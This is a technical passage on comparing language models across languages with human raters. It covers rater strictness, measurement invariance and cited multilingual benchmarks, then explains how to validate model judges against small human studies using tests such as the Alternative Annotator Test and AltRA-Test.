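Suppose the example team also translates its prompts into Japanese and has raters grade single responses from 1 to 5. Model B averages 4.1 in Spanish and 3.7 in Japanese. B may well be worse in Japanese, but the two averages come from different people, who judged different responses to different prompts. The 0.4-point gap has four possible causes.

| Cause | How it could lower the Japanese average |
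|---|---|
| The model | B writes stiffer or less accurate text in Japanese |
| The translated prompts | The Japanese prompts contain errors or ask for something harder |
| Use of the scale | People in Japan give a 4 where people in Spain would give a 5 |
| The rater pool | The Japanese raters are professional translators and the Spanish raters are students |

The causes can also offset one another. If people in Japan generally grade 0.3 points lower, and these raters are another 0.2 points stricter, B's Japanese responses would have to be 0.1 points better than its Spanish ones to produce the same gap.

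Model A's grades narrow down the possibilities. If A also falls by 0.4 points, from 3.8 to 3.4, any of the four causes could be responsible. If A scores 3.8 in both languages, general strictness can't explain B's drop, because the same people graded both models. Either B is weaker than A in Japanese, or something about the Japanese prompts or raters puts B in particular at a disadvantage.

### How people in different countries use a scale

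Survey researchers have long studied how people in different countries use rating scales. In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (1995), Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson compared school students' answers on seven-point scales. Students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than students in Canada and the United States, and the US students chose the extremes most often. But the differences were small and hardly affected comparisons of average answers.

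Different standards can reverse a result. Gary King and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in their government. The Chinese respondents reported having more. Both groups also rated the same short descriptions of imaginary citizens, and these ratings showed that the Chinese respondents had a much lower standard for what counted as having a say. After the researchers corrected for this, the Mexican respondents ranked higher.

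These respondents were describing themselves, so the effects may be larger or smaller when people grade a model's response. Scores also depend on how the grades are worded, as inconsistent translations of "fair" in health surveys showed. A team can't correct for these effects by adding a few tenths of a point to every Japanese score, because national averages don't measure how strict its own three raters are.

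### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

A rating has measurement invariance if responses of equal quality get the same grade in both languages, apart from chance. A simple model of a grade shows what has to match:

grade = τ + λ × quality + error

Here τ sets the general level of the grades, and λ is how much a grade rises when quality rises by one point. If λ is the same in both languages (metric invariance), the team can compare B's lead over A in Spanish with its lead in Japanese. Comparing B's average grades between the languages also requires the same τ (scalar invariance). Suppose λ is 1 for the Spanish raters and 0.5 for the Japanese raters, who rarely give grades outside the middle of the scale. B's real lead of 0.4 points would then appear as 0.4 in Spanish and 0.2 in Japanese.

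Differential item functioning concerns a single prompt. It occurs when equally able systems or people have different odds of success on the same item in two languages. Researchers can test for it with a regression:

ln(odds of success) = a + b × ability + c × language

Language is 0 for English and 1 for Spanish, and c is 0 if the prompt works the same way in both. Suppose models of a certain ability write an acceptable poem for the letter W prompt 90% of the time in English and 50% of the time in Spanish. The odds of an acceptable poem are 9 in English and 1 in Spanish, so c is −ln(9), or about −2.2.

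The test usually estimates ability from the other prompts, so it will flag the letter W prompt if most of the others are equally hard in both languages. But if Spanish raters are stricter about every prompt, the lower scores will be interpreted as lower ability, and the test won't flag any of the prompts.

Psychologists typically run these tests on hundreds of people per language. In the example, the two models take the place of those people, so each prompt has only two responses per language, far too few to estimate a, b and c for every prompt. Collecting more responses from the same two models would make the estimates for those models more precise, but wouldn't show how models in general behave.

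Having few raters is just as serious a problem. Suppose individual raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With three raters per language, the standard error of the gap between the two pools is

0.4 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.33 points

The 95% margin is therefore about 0.64 points either way, so the choice of raters alone could easily produce the 0.4-point gap, no matter how many prompts they judge. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 32 raters per language.

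### One grader for 100 Basque prompts

A study with a single grader can still compare models within one language. In *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024) adapted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to Basque. For the human evaluation, they randomly sampled 100 prompts from an English test set, excluding coding but covering every other category, and translated them by hand. A native Basque speaker marked each model's answers as correct if they completed the whole task without false information, partially correct if they left something out or contained inaccuracies, and wrong if they failed to do what the prompt asked.

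The researchers report a gain of 24 points from training the model on machine-translated instructions and preferences. With 100 prompts, the margin of error for this difference is roughly 14 points either way, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain all of it. The grader's general strictness can't explain the gain, since the same person graded every model. But that person may have liked one model's style more than other Basque speakers would.

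The design supports the claim that training greatly improved the model's Basque answers, at least in this grader's view. It can't show how much worse the model's Basque is than its English, because a different person would have to grade the English answers.

Corral and colleagues had better evidence on that question from tests that a program can mark. A native speaker translated 250 to 270 questions from each of four English tests, and the researchers provided the matching English questions. Across all the models, scores were 13.28 points lower in Basque than in English. Raters can't have caused this gap, so the remaining explanations are the models and the translation.

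Further training helps to separate the effect of poor translation from that of a model's limited ability in the language. After the Llama model was trained on more Basque text, its average on 12 Basque tests rose from 48.75 to 61.22, while its English average fell by 1.96 points. The Basque questions hadn't changed, so the original model scored 12 points lower because of its limited ability in Basque, not because of poor translation.

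### Five raters in each of 15 languages

In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate five English marketing emails into 15 languages. The title comes from the pun "will you brie mine?", which models often translated as "be my cheese". Five native speakers of each language graded every model's translations from 0 to 3, both as a whole and on 25 selected phrases, producing 13,125 phrase ratings.

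| Type of phrase | Phrases | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 4 | 2.20 |
| Cultural concepts | 13 | 2.19 |
| Idioms | 4 | 1.65 |
| Puns | 4 | 1.45 |

Agreement on the phrases was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45. For whole emails, GPT-5 had the highest average (2.10) and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B the lowest (1.09).

Since all the models worked from the same English emails, errors in translated prompts can't explain differences between languages. The emails may still be harder to translate into some languages than others, which would be differential item functioning. For example, a pun that works in Dutch may have no equivalent in Korean.

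The raters' strictness varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.70 on the log-odds scale in the researchers' statistical model. A rater one standard deviation stricter than average therefore has about half the odds of giving a particular grade or higher. For two groups of five raters, the 95% margin for the difference in average strictness is 1.96 × 0.70 × √(2/5) = 0.87. Two languages with equally good translations could thus differ by a factor of 2.4 in their odds of a good grade.

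The Mandarin translations, rated in Taiwan, scored significantly higher than the Spanish ones, rated in Mexico. The statistical model allows for differences between individual raters, so the chance selection of five particular people is unlikely to explain the whole result. But each person rated only one language, so the model can't separate the effect of better translations from that of a general habit in Taiwan of giving higher scores.

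The comparisons between models are more trustworthy, because every rater graded all seven models. Aya Expanse averaged only 0.16 in Swahili and 0.15 in Urdu, far below the others. Strict grading can't explain this gap, so the model almost certainly translates poorly into both languages. The study used only five emails, all of them marketing, so it can't show how the models would rank on other kinds of text.

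### The WMT 2025 ratings

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ran a larger comparison, described in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). People graded responses from 1 to 7 on separate criteria, with descriptions of grades 1, 3, 5 and 7.

One part used open requests, such as writing a news article about a new shopping centre. The researchers wrote the requests in English with some help from language models, had models localise them, and asked native speakers to correct the results. Raters graded 16 models on the same 46 requests in each of ten languages. GPT-4.1 had the highest average (6.13), just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.09), and the top ten models were within 0.26 points of one another. The models differed more in naturalness than in coherence or instruction following. The main results combine all ten languages,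 so they support an overall ranking but don't show how a model's quality varies by language.

In the other part, models summarized product and restaurant reviews. The published averages cover 17 models in 12 languages. In each language, raters graded 18 summaries per model, or 306 in total. The table shows the results for Spanish and Japanese.

| Model | Spanish | Japanese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
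| Claude 4 | 5.86 | 5.96 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.68 | 5.71 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.79 | 5.44 | −0.35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 5.72 | 5.15 | −0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.89 | 2.68 | −1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.04 | 3.58 | −1.46 |
| Average of all 17 | 5.48 | 5.06 | −0.42 |

Three models scored slightly higher in Japanese and several small ones lost more than a point, so the Japanese raters did not simply grade everything 0.42 points lower. The small models most likely lost more because they write poor Japanese. However, the Japanese raters may also have used more of the scale, agreeing with the Spanish raters about good summaries but giving bad ones much lower grades. This would mean a larger λ in the formula for a grade.

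If raters in one language use the scale differently, but do so in the same way for every model, the order of the models can't change. Qwen3 ranked third of 17 in Spanish and 12th in Japanese, which suggests a real weakness in Japanese, but 18 summaries per model are too few to be sure. In both languages, the researchers could distinguish only Mistral 7B from the rest.

Ranking the languages by difficulty is harder still. Kocmi and colleagues call Japanese the most challenging language, but in their results the 17 models have lower average scores in Czech (4.99) and Egyptian Arabic (4.15). Reading the responses can be more informative than comparing averages. Models often failed to write in the requested language or dialect, and in the task's translation tests they mostly produced standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian. A low score for the wrong dialect reflects a failure by the model, even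 if some raters penalize it more than others.

### Making ratings more comparable

The example team should first compare A and B within each language, using the same raters for both models, and then check whether B's lead differs between languages. If B gets 57.5% of the votes in English and 50% in Spanish, each share has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 6.4 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −5 to 20 points, so B's lead may be the same in both languages. Detecting a 7.5-point difference with 80% power would take about 460 prompts in each language. The team would need fewer if B tends to win on the same prompts in both languages, because it could compare the results prompt by prompt.

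Win rates are comparable across languages only if raters in every language judge the same pairs of models. They aren't comparable if Spanish raters compare model B with model A while Japanese raters compare B with a weaker model. Dropping a model only in the languages where it fails causes the same problem. In the WMT summaries, one model wrote Polish instead of Czech, and the researchers left it out of the human ratings in all languages. This kept the comparison fair, though readers need to know about the failure.

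The team could estimate how strict each pool is by having both grade the same reference responses, much as the survey by King and colleagues used descriptions of imaginary citizens. The team could translate 20 responses of varying quality into both languages and mix them with the models' responses. If the references average 3.9 in Spanish and 3.6 in Japanese, then 0.3 of B's 0.4-point gap probably comes from the raters. But if the difference between the two pools' grades has a standard deviation of 0.6 points across references, the 95% margin of error on that 0.3 is about 0.26 either way. A poor Japanese translation of the references would also make the Japanese raters look stricter than they are.

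One way round this is to have raters who also know English grade the same set of English responses. This would have been possible in *Be My Cheese?*, where all the raters were fluent in English. The method relies on people being equally strict in both languages, which they may not be. In a survey of 26 countries, *Response Styles in Cross-National Survey Research* (2006), Anne-Wil Harzing found that people gave more middle answers to questionnaires in English than to ones in their own language.

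Bilingual raters can judge the Spanish and Japanese responses directly, but few people know both languages equally well. Someone who uses English every day may also be more tolerant of Spanish that sounds translated from English. It is safer to use bilingual raters to link the ratings of two groups of ordinary readers than to have them replace those readers.

Evaluators should publish each language's result with its own confidence interval. A combined win rate of 55% could come from 55% in every language, or from 65% in Spanish and 45% in Japanese. In *Déjà Vu* (2025), Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues draw on the longer experience of machine translation researchers. They recommend testing differences for statistical significance and reporting results by language as well as on average. They also advise researchers to explain how they translated the prompts, and to publish the prompts and the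 models' outputs so that others can check the evaluation.

A gap between languages can be partly due to chance, even when no human raters are involved. In the WMT task, a program scored the answers to linguistics puzzles, and Claude 4 got 33.8 out of 100 in Spanish but 24.6 in English. The researchers suggest that scores might vary just as much if the model answered the puzzles again in a single language.

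### Finding the cause of a gap between voice agents

A recent test of voice agents, which handle phone calls for companies, offers good practice in separating these causes. *EVA-Bench* (2026) has a simulated caller speak to an agent in 213 scenarios. ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench Data 2.0* (2026) describes a version in which the calls concern flights, computer support and healthcare staff, and each scenario has one correct final state for the company's records. *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, December 2026) extended the test to other languages.

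According to Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), a machine-written French summary, the project tested six systems in nine languages. Accuracy on the first attempt averaged 17 points lower than in English. The gap was 35 points in Japanese, 26 in Korean and 6 in German. A Cartesia system fell from 86% in English to 32% in Japanese, and an ElevenLabs system fell from 79% to 26%. A Gemini system scored 50% in Japanese.

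Human raters did not produce these scores, but each of the four causes has an equivalent here. The agent may misunderstand Japanese speech or use its tools incorrectly. The localised scenarios may contain errors, or the simulated caller may speak unnatural Japanese. The benchmark also uses model judges, which may be stricter in some languages than in others.

Two of the six systems lost 54 and 53 points. If the 35-point loss is a simple average over all six, the other four lost an average of about 26. All six faced the same scenarios, so the extra losses probably have something to do with those two systems. The loss that all six share could come from any of the causes, including a general weakness in Japanese.

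Running the scenarios as text is one way to check them. ServiceNow did this for the English version to make sure that at least one strong model could solve each scenario. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) compared text systems with voice agents in several languages on a similar benchmark. In Korean, text systems completed 82.0% of the tasks and voice agents completed 40.9%. Most of the Korean tasks were therefore solvable, but the text systems used different models from the voice agents, so speech may not account for the whole gap.

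Ray and colleagues also had native speakers review 30 calls per language and find the first serious error in each call. The simulated caller was at fault in only 5 of the 180 calls, so the agents are the more likely source of the problem. Checking callers' identities caused much of the trouble. Agents found the right customer record in 81–85% of English calls but only 26–56% of Korean ones, often because they confused family names with given names.

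Changing one part of the test at a time would give stronger evidence. *SEATauBench* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, has one version in which only the conversation is in the local language and another in which only the descriptions of the agent's tools are. *τ-Multilingual* tried giving Mandarin-speaking callers English names. One GPT system's completion rate on 30 tasks then fell from 36.7% to 20.0%, while a Gemini system's stayed at 53.3%. English names therefore aren't a simple fix, although the GPT system's drop was only five tasks.

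Ray and colleagues compare systems within each language and measure each language's gap from English. They decline to rank the languages because the voices, names and callers change with the language, and because they have not calibrated their measure of naturalness across languages.

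## Using a small human study to test a model judge

Comparing B's lead in English and Spanish could take 460 prompts in each language, or 46 hours of human rating at three minutes per pair. A model judge is much faster. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) had GPT-4 rate the responses of 12 model set-ups in English and Swedish, which took 15–20 minutes and cost about $100. Many teams now use a judge for most of the rating and have people rate only enough responses to check whether the judge can be trusted.

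### How to run the check

A basic check has five steps:

1. Draw items at random from those the judge will rate, in the same languages and from the same kinds of model. Leave out any items that helped the team write the judge's instructions.
2. Have at least three people rate each item, with the same instructions as the judge and without seeing its verdicts.
3. Run the judge with a fixed model version and wording, showing each pair of responses in both orders.
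4. Compare the judge with the raters, and the raters with one another, on the same items.
5. Apply a rule for accepting the judge that the team wrote down beforehand.

Studies often report only the judge's rate of agreement with the human verdict. If it agreed on 80 of 100 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%, so the judge could be rather poor or very good.

The 80% also means little unless readers know how often people agree with one another on the same items. In the example study, pairs of raters gave the same verdict 56.7% of the time. Suppose a judge matches all three raters on 24 of the 32 unanimous prompts, two raters on 34 of the 40 prompts that split two to one, and one rater on each of the 8 three-way splits. It then agrees with the majority on 58 of the 72 prompts that have one, or 81%. It matches the average rater on 61.7% of all prompts, slightly more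 often than the raters match one another. If the raters had agreed with one another 95% of the time, 81% agreement with the majority would be a bad result.

A useless judge can agree with human raters often if most of the raters' verdicts are the same. If each rater accepts 87.5% of the responses, a judge that accepts everything agrees with each of them 87.5% of the time.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

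In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a rule for deciding whether a model judge can replace a human rater. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

The team first sets aside rater 1. For each prompt, it counts how many of the other two raters the judge matches, and how many rater 1 matches. The judge's score, ρ(judge), is the share of prompts on which it matches at least as many as rater 1 does. The rater's score, ρ(rater), is the share on which rater 1 matches at least as many as the judge. Prompts on which they do equally well count for both. The team then tests whether

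ρ(judge) > ρ(rater) − ε

Here ε is an allowance given to the judge because it is cheaper than a person. The team repeats the comparison for raters 2 and 3 and corrects the p-values for running three related tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half the raters. For numerical grades, the test uses the distance between grades instead of counting matches.

The table applies the test to the judge from the example, with ε at 0.1.

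| Rater left out | Judge closer to the other two | Rater closer | Equal | ρ(judge) | ρ(rater) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12 | 52 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 52 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.001 |

After the correction, the judge wins against raters 1 and 3, so it passes. With ε at 0, it would win against none of them. Passing therefore shows that a judge is unlikely to be much worse than most of these raters, but doesn't prove that it is better than people.

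A majority vote includes the vote of the rater being compared with it, and leaving that rater out solves this problem. But the basic test can still pass a judge that accepts everything. Such a judge does worse than the omitted rater only on responses that all three raters reject, and does better whenever the omitted rater is the only one to reject. When raters accept most responses, lone rejections can easily be more common than unanimous ones. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for this situation.

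They tried six models with four versions of the instructions on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and instructions passed. With up to 24 combinations per dataset, some may have passed by luck, so a team that tries several should test the one it chooses again on new items.

### When different people rate different items

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to rate every item, which is rare in crowd studies. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) describes a version that drops this requirement. Each item still needs at least three human ratings, but it doesn't matter who gave them.

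AltRA-Test measures what happens to agreement when the judge takes one person's place. A program draws items at random, with repeats, and picks three human ratings for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one of the three ratings with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. After a few hundred such draws, the judge passes if alpha stayed within a set allowance of the human figure in more than 95% of them. The usual allowance is

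0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

In the example, the raters' alpha is about 0.33, so the allowance is 0.067. Alpha with the judge could therefore fall to about 0.26. A judge that accepts everything would do badly here, because alpha corrects for chance. When rejections are rare, adding such a judge to a panel of three roughly halves alpha.

In simulations with 100 items, the test passed 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. It outperformed the older test, whose three inventors also worked on the new one. On a set of images with known correct labels, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

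Omar and colleagues also tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard set of instructions, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task. On MultiPref, the collection of response pairs where many disagreements came from length and format, the human alpha was 0.28. It rose to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person, but fell to 0.24 with GPT-5.6 Terra and to 0.12 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

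The researchers advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2, because the allowance grows as people agree less. Below about 0.1, even a judge that answers at random can pass, so the story study with an alpha of 0.07 would be unsuitable for the test.

The basic test is also unsuitable if the judge must represent different groups of people. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four judges passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. Only one, Gemma 3 12B, also passed within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A team that needs a representative judge can test each group separately or, if it has no information about groups, use a stricter version of the test that also fails judges that make the ratings too uniform.

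Neither test can detect a mistake that the judge shares with the raters, such as preferring the smoother but wrong answer about Tanzania's capital.

### When judges agree with each other more than with people

Model judges may agree with one another only because they share the same tendencies. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language skills, compared three small judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with three professional linguists. Each judge and linguist graded how well 300 round-trip translations of English sentences preserved the meaning. The linguists saw exactly the same material as the judges.

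| Raters compared | Krippendorff's alpha | Average correlation between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with judge | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Linguist with linguist | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Judge with linguist | – | 0.65 |

The judges' average grade correlated at 0.78 with the linguists' average. Burkert and colleagues point out that this is at least as high as the 0.71 between individual linguists, and call the panel of judges a reliable stand-in for human consensus. But averaging three grades removes some of the noise, so the two figures aren't comparable. If two linguists correlate at 0.71, the averages of two separate panels of three linguists should correlate at about 0.88. The judges' correlation is close to this but lower.

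Averaging over more judges wouldn't remove the errors they share. In this study, the judges graded 0.21 points lower than the linguists on a five-point scale. That matters little for ranking models if the judges are equally strict with all of them.

Consistency across repeated runs is even weaker evidence of a judge's quality. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, from September 2026, had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B score 300 responses three times each on a 100-point scale. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But Llama's scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average score from nine people, and Qwen's at only 0.340. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.531. On average, Llama's scores were 23 points too high and Qwen's were 9.5 points too high.

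The judges were small, older models, and all the responses came from a tiny version of GPT-2, so current models might do much better. But the nine people agreed almost perfectly, so disagreement between them can't explain the low correlations. The correlations were highest on factual questions, at 0.59 and 0.68, but only 0.16 and 0.13 on writing, which is a reason to check open prompts separately.

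### Judges in other languages

Researchers have tested judges mostly in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language technology papers. Of 650 that mentioned language models as judges, only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most relied on a single judge, and the survey found that researchers tended to trust its verdicts too much.

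In the English–Swedish study, three bilingual people graded the correctness of responses to 300 prompts from 20 tasks. The researchers measured how often GPT-4, an earlier judge, put two responses in the same order as people did, counting ties. In English, it did so 81% of the time with a reference answer and 62% without one. In Swedish, agreement was 4.4 points lower without a reference answer and hardly changed with one.

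Without references, GPT-4's grades were too high. It gave the lowest grade to only 65% of the responses that people had graded lowest, compared with 88% when it had references. In a task that asked models to reword a question as much as possible, GPT-4 often gave full marks for a tiny change, such as replacing "bring" with "take". Even with references, its accuracy on English tasks with long answers was only 58%. Doostmohammadi and colleagues found the judge weakest on free-form requests, where an automatic judge would be most useful.

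In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) tested model judges in English, Spanish and Basque on FLASK, a set of 2,000 responses, each graded by three people. The table shows the correlations between the judges' grades and the human grades.

| Judge | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Command A, from Cohere | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
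| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| M-Prometheus, trained to judge in several languages | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-5.2 was the best judge in all three languages, but its grades followed the human grades less closely in Spanish and Basque. Translation may explain part of the drop. The Spanish and Basque sets were machine-translated from English, so a judge that correctly marked down a clumsy translation would seem to disagree with people. The experiment also can't show whether GPT-5.2 would agree with Spanish readers about responses originally written in Spanish.

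Good results on one dataset may not carry over to another. Training Latxa 70B, a model adapted to Basque, on translated grading examples raised its correlation with the reference grades on new items of the same kind from 0.80 to 0.90 in English. On FLASK, the correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.44 in English, and it also fell in Spanish and Basque. English grading instructions worked better than translated ones on the first dataset but made little difference to the correlations on FLASK.

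The example team therefore can't check its judge in English and assume it works in Spanish. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends testing both the judge and the prompting strategy in each language before relying on them. M-GATE avoids the problem by having its judges read only English, but like other round-trip tests, it can't show whether a Spanish toast sounds natural.

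### Using a judge that makes mistakes

A judge can still be useful if the team knows how often it is wrong. Suppose human ratings show that a judge accepts 90% of acceptable responses and 40% of unacceptable ones. If the true share of acceptable responses is t, the judge will accept

0.9t + 0.4(1 − t)

If the judge accepts 75% of model B's responses and 65% of model A's, the true shares are 70% and 50%, so the judge's mistakes have reduced the gap from 20 points to 10.

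*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents a correction of this kind, with intervals that also allow for uncertainty in the human ratings. If the 40% comes from only 20 unacceptable responses, for example, its margin of error is about 21 points. The calculation above also assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models. If the judge rates B's responses higher because of their style, the team needs separate error rates for A and B.

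The team could also use the judge for only some prompts. *Trust or Escalate* estimates a judge's confidence in each verdict and accepts the verdict only if that confidence is high enough to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. The team could give the remaining prompts to its raters, though these may be the hardest.

### Whether a judge can be better than the raters

The argument for a validated judge is that three tired people set a low standard, since they may skim long responses, miss factual errors or share an unusual taste. A model judge doesn't get tired and can rate thousands of prompts. Judges passed AltRA-Test in 71 cases, and in 49 of these, replacing a person with the judge increased agreement. Omar and colleagues suggest that such a judge is better than another person from the same pool.

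Validating a model judge requires human ratings. Without them, nobody would have known that the two consistent judges were wrong about most kinds of question. When a team wants to know what readers prefer, readers' ratings are what it is trying to predict. A judge can predict those ratings better than a single rater does, but it can't be right about preferences if readers in general disagree with it. For factual accuracy, checked facts can show that both the judge and the raters are wrong.

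Both arguments are sound, and the practical disagreement is about how long a successful check stays valid. The evidence favours repeating the check often, because results change with the task, the language and the judge's training. M-GATE's developers plan to compare any replacement judge with human ratings before using it. A good judge can reduce the number of human ratings a team needs, but the team should keep collecting some.

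For a single comparison on 80 prompts, the example team should skip the judge. Checking it on 100 prompts with three raters would take 15 hours, three more than having people do the whole study. A judge makes more sense if the team plans to test new versions every month.

This approach is less helpful for detecting very small differences. If B's true win rate is 52.5%, the team needs about 3,140 prompts to detect B's lead, and a judge could rate them cheaply. But suppose the judge and the human majority pick different winners on 20 of the 100 prompts in the check. The team then knows the judge's bias towards either model only to within about 9 points, far more than B's 2.5-point lead. Reducing that margin to 2.5 points would take human verdicts on about 1,200 prompts.
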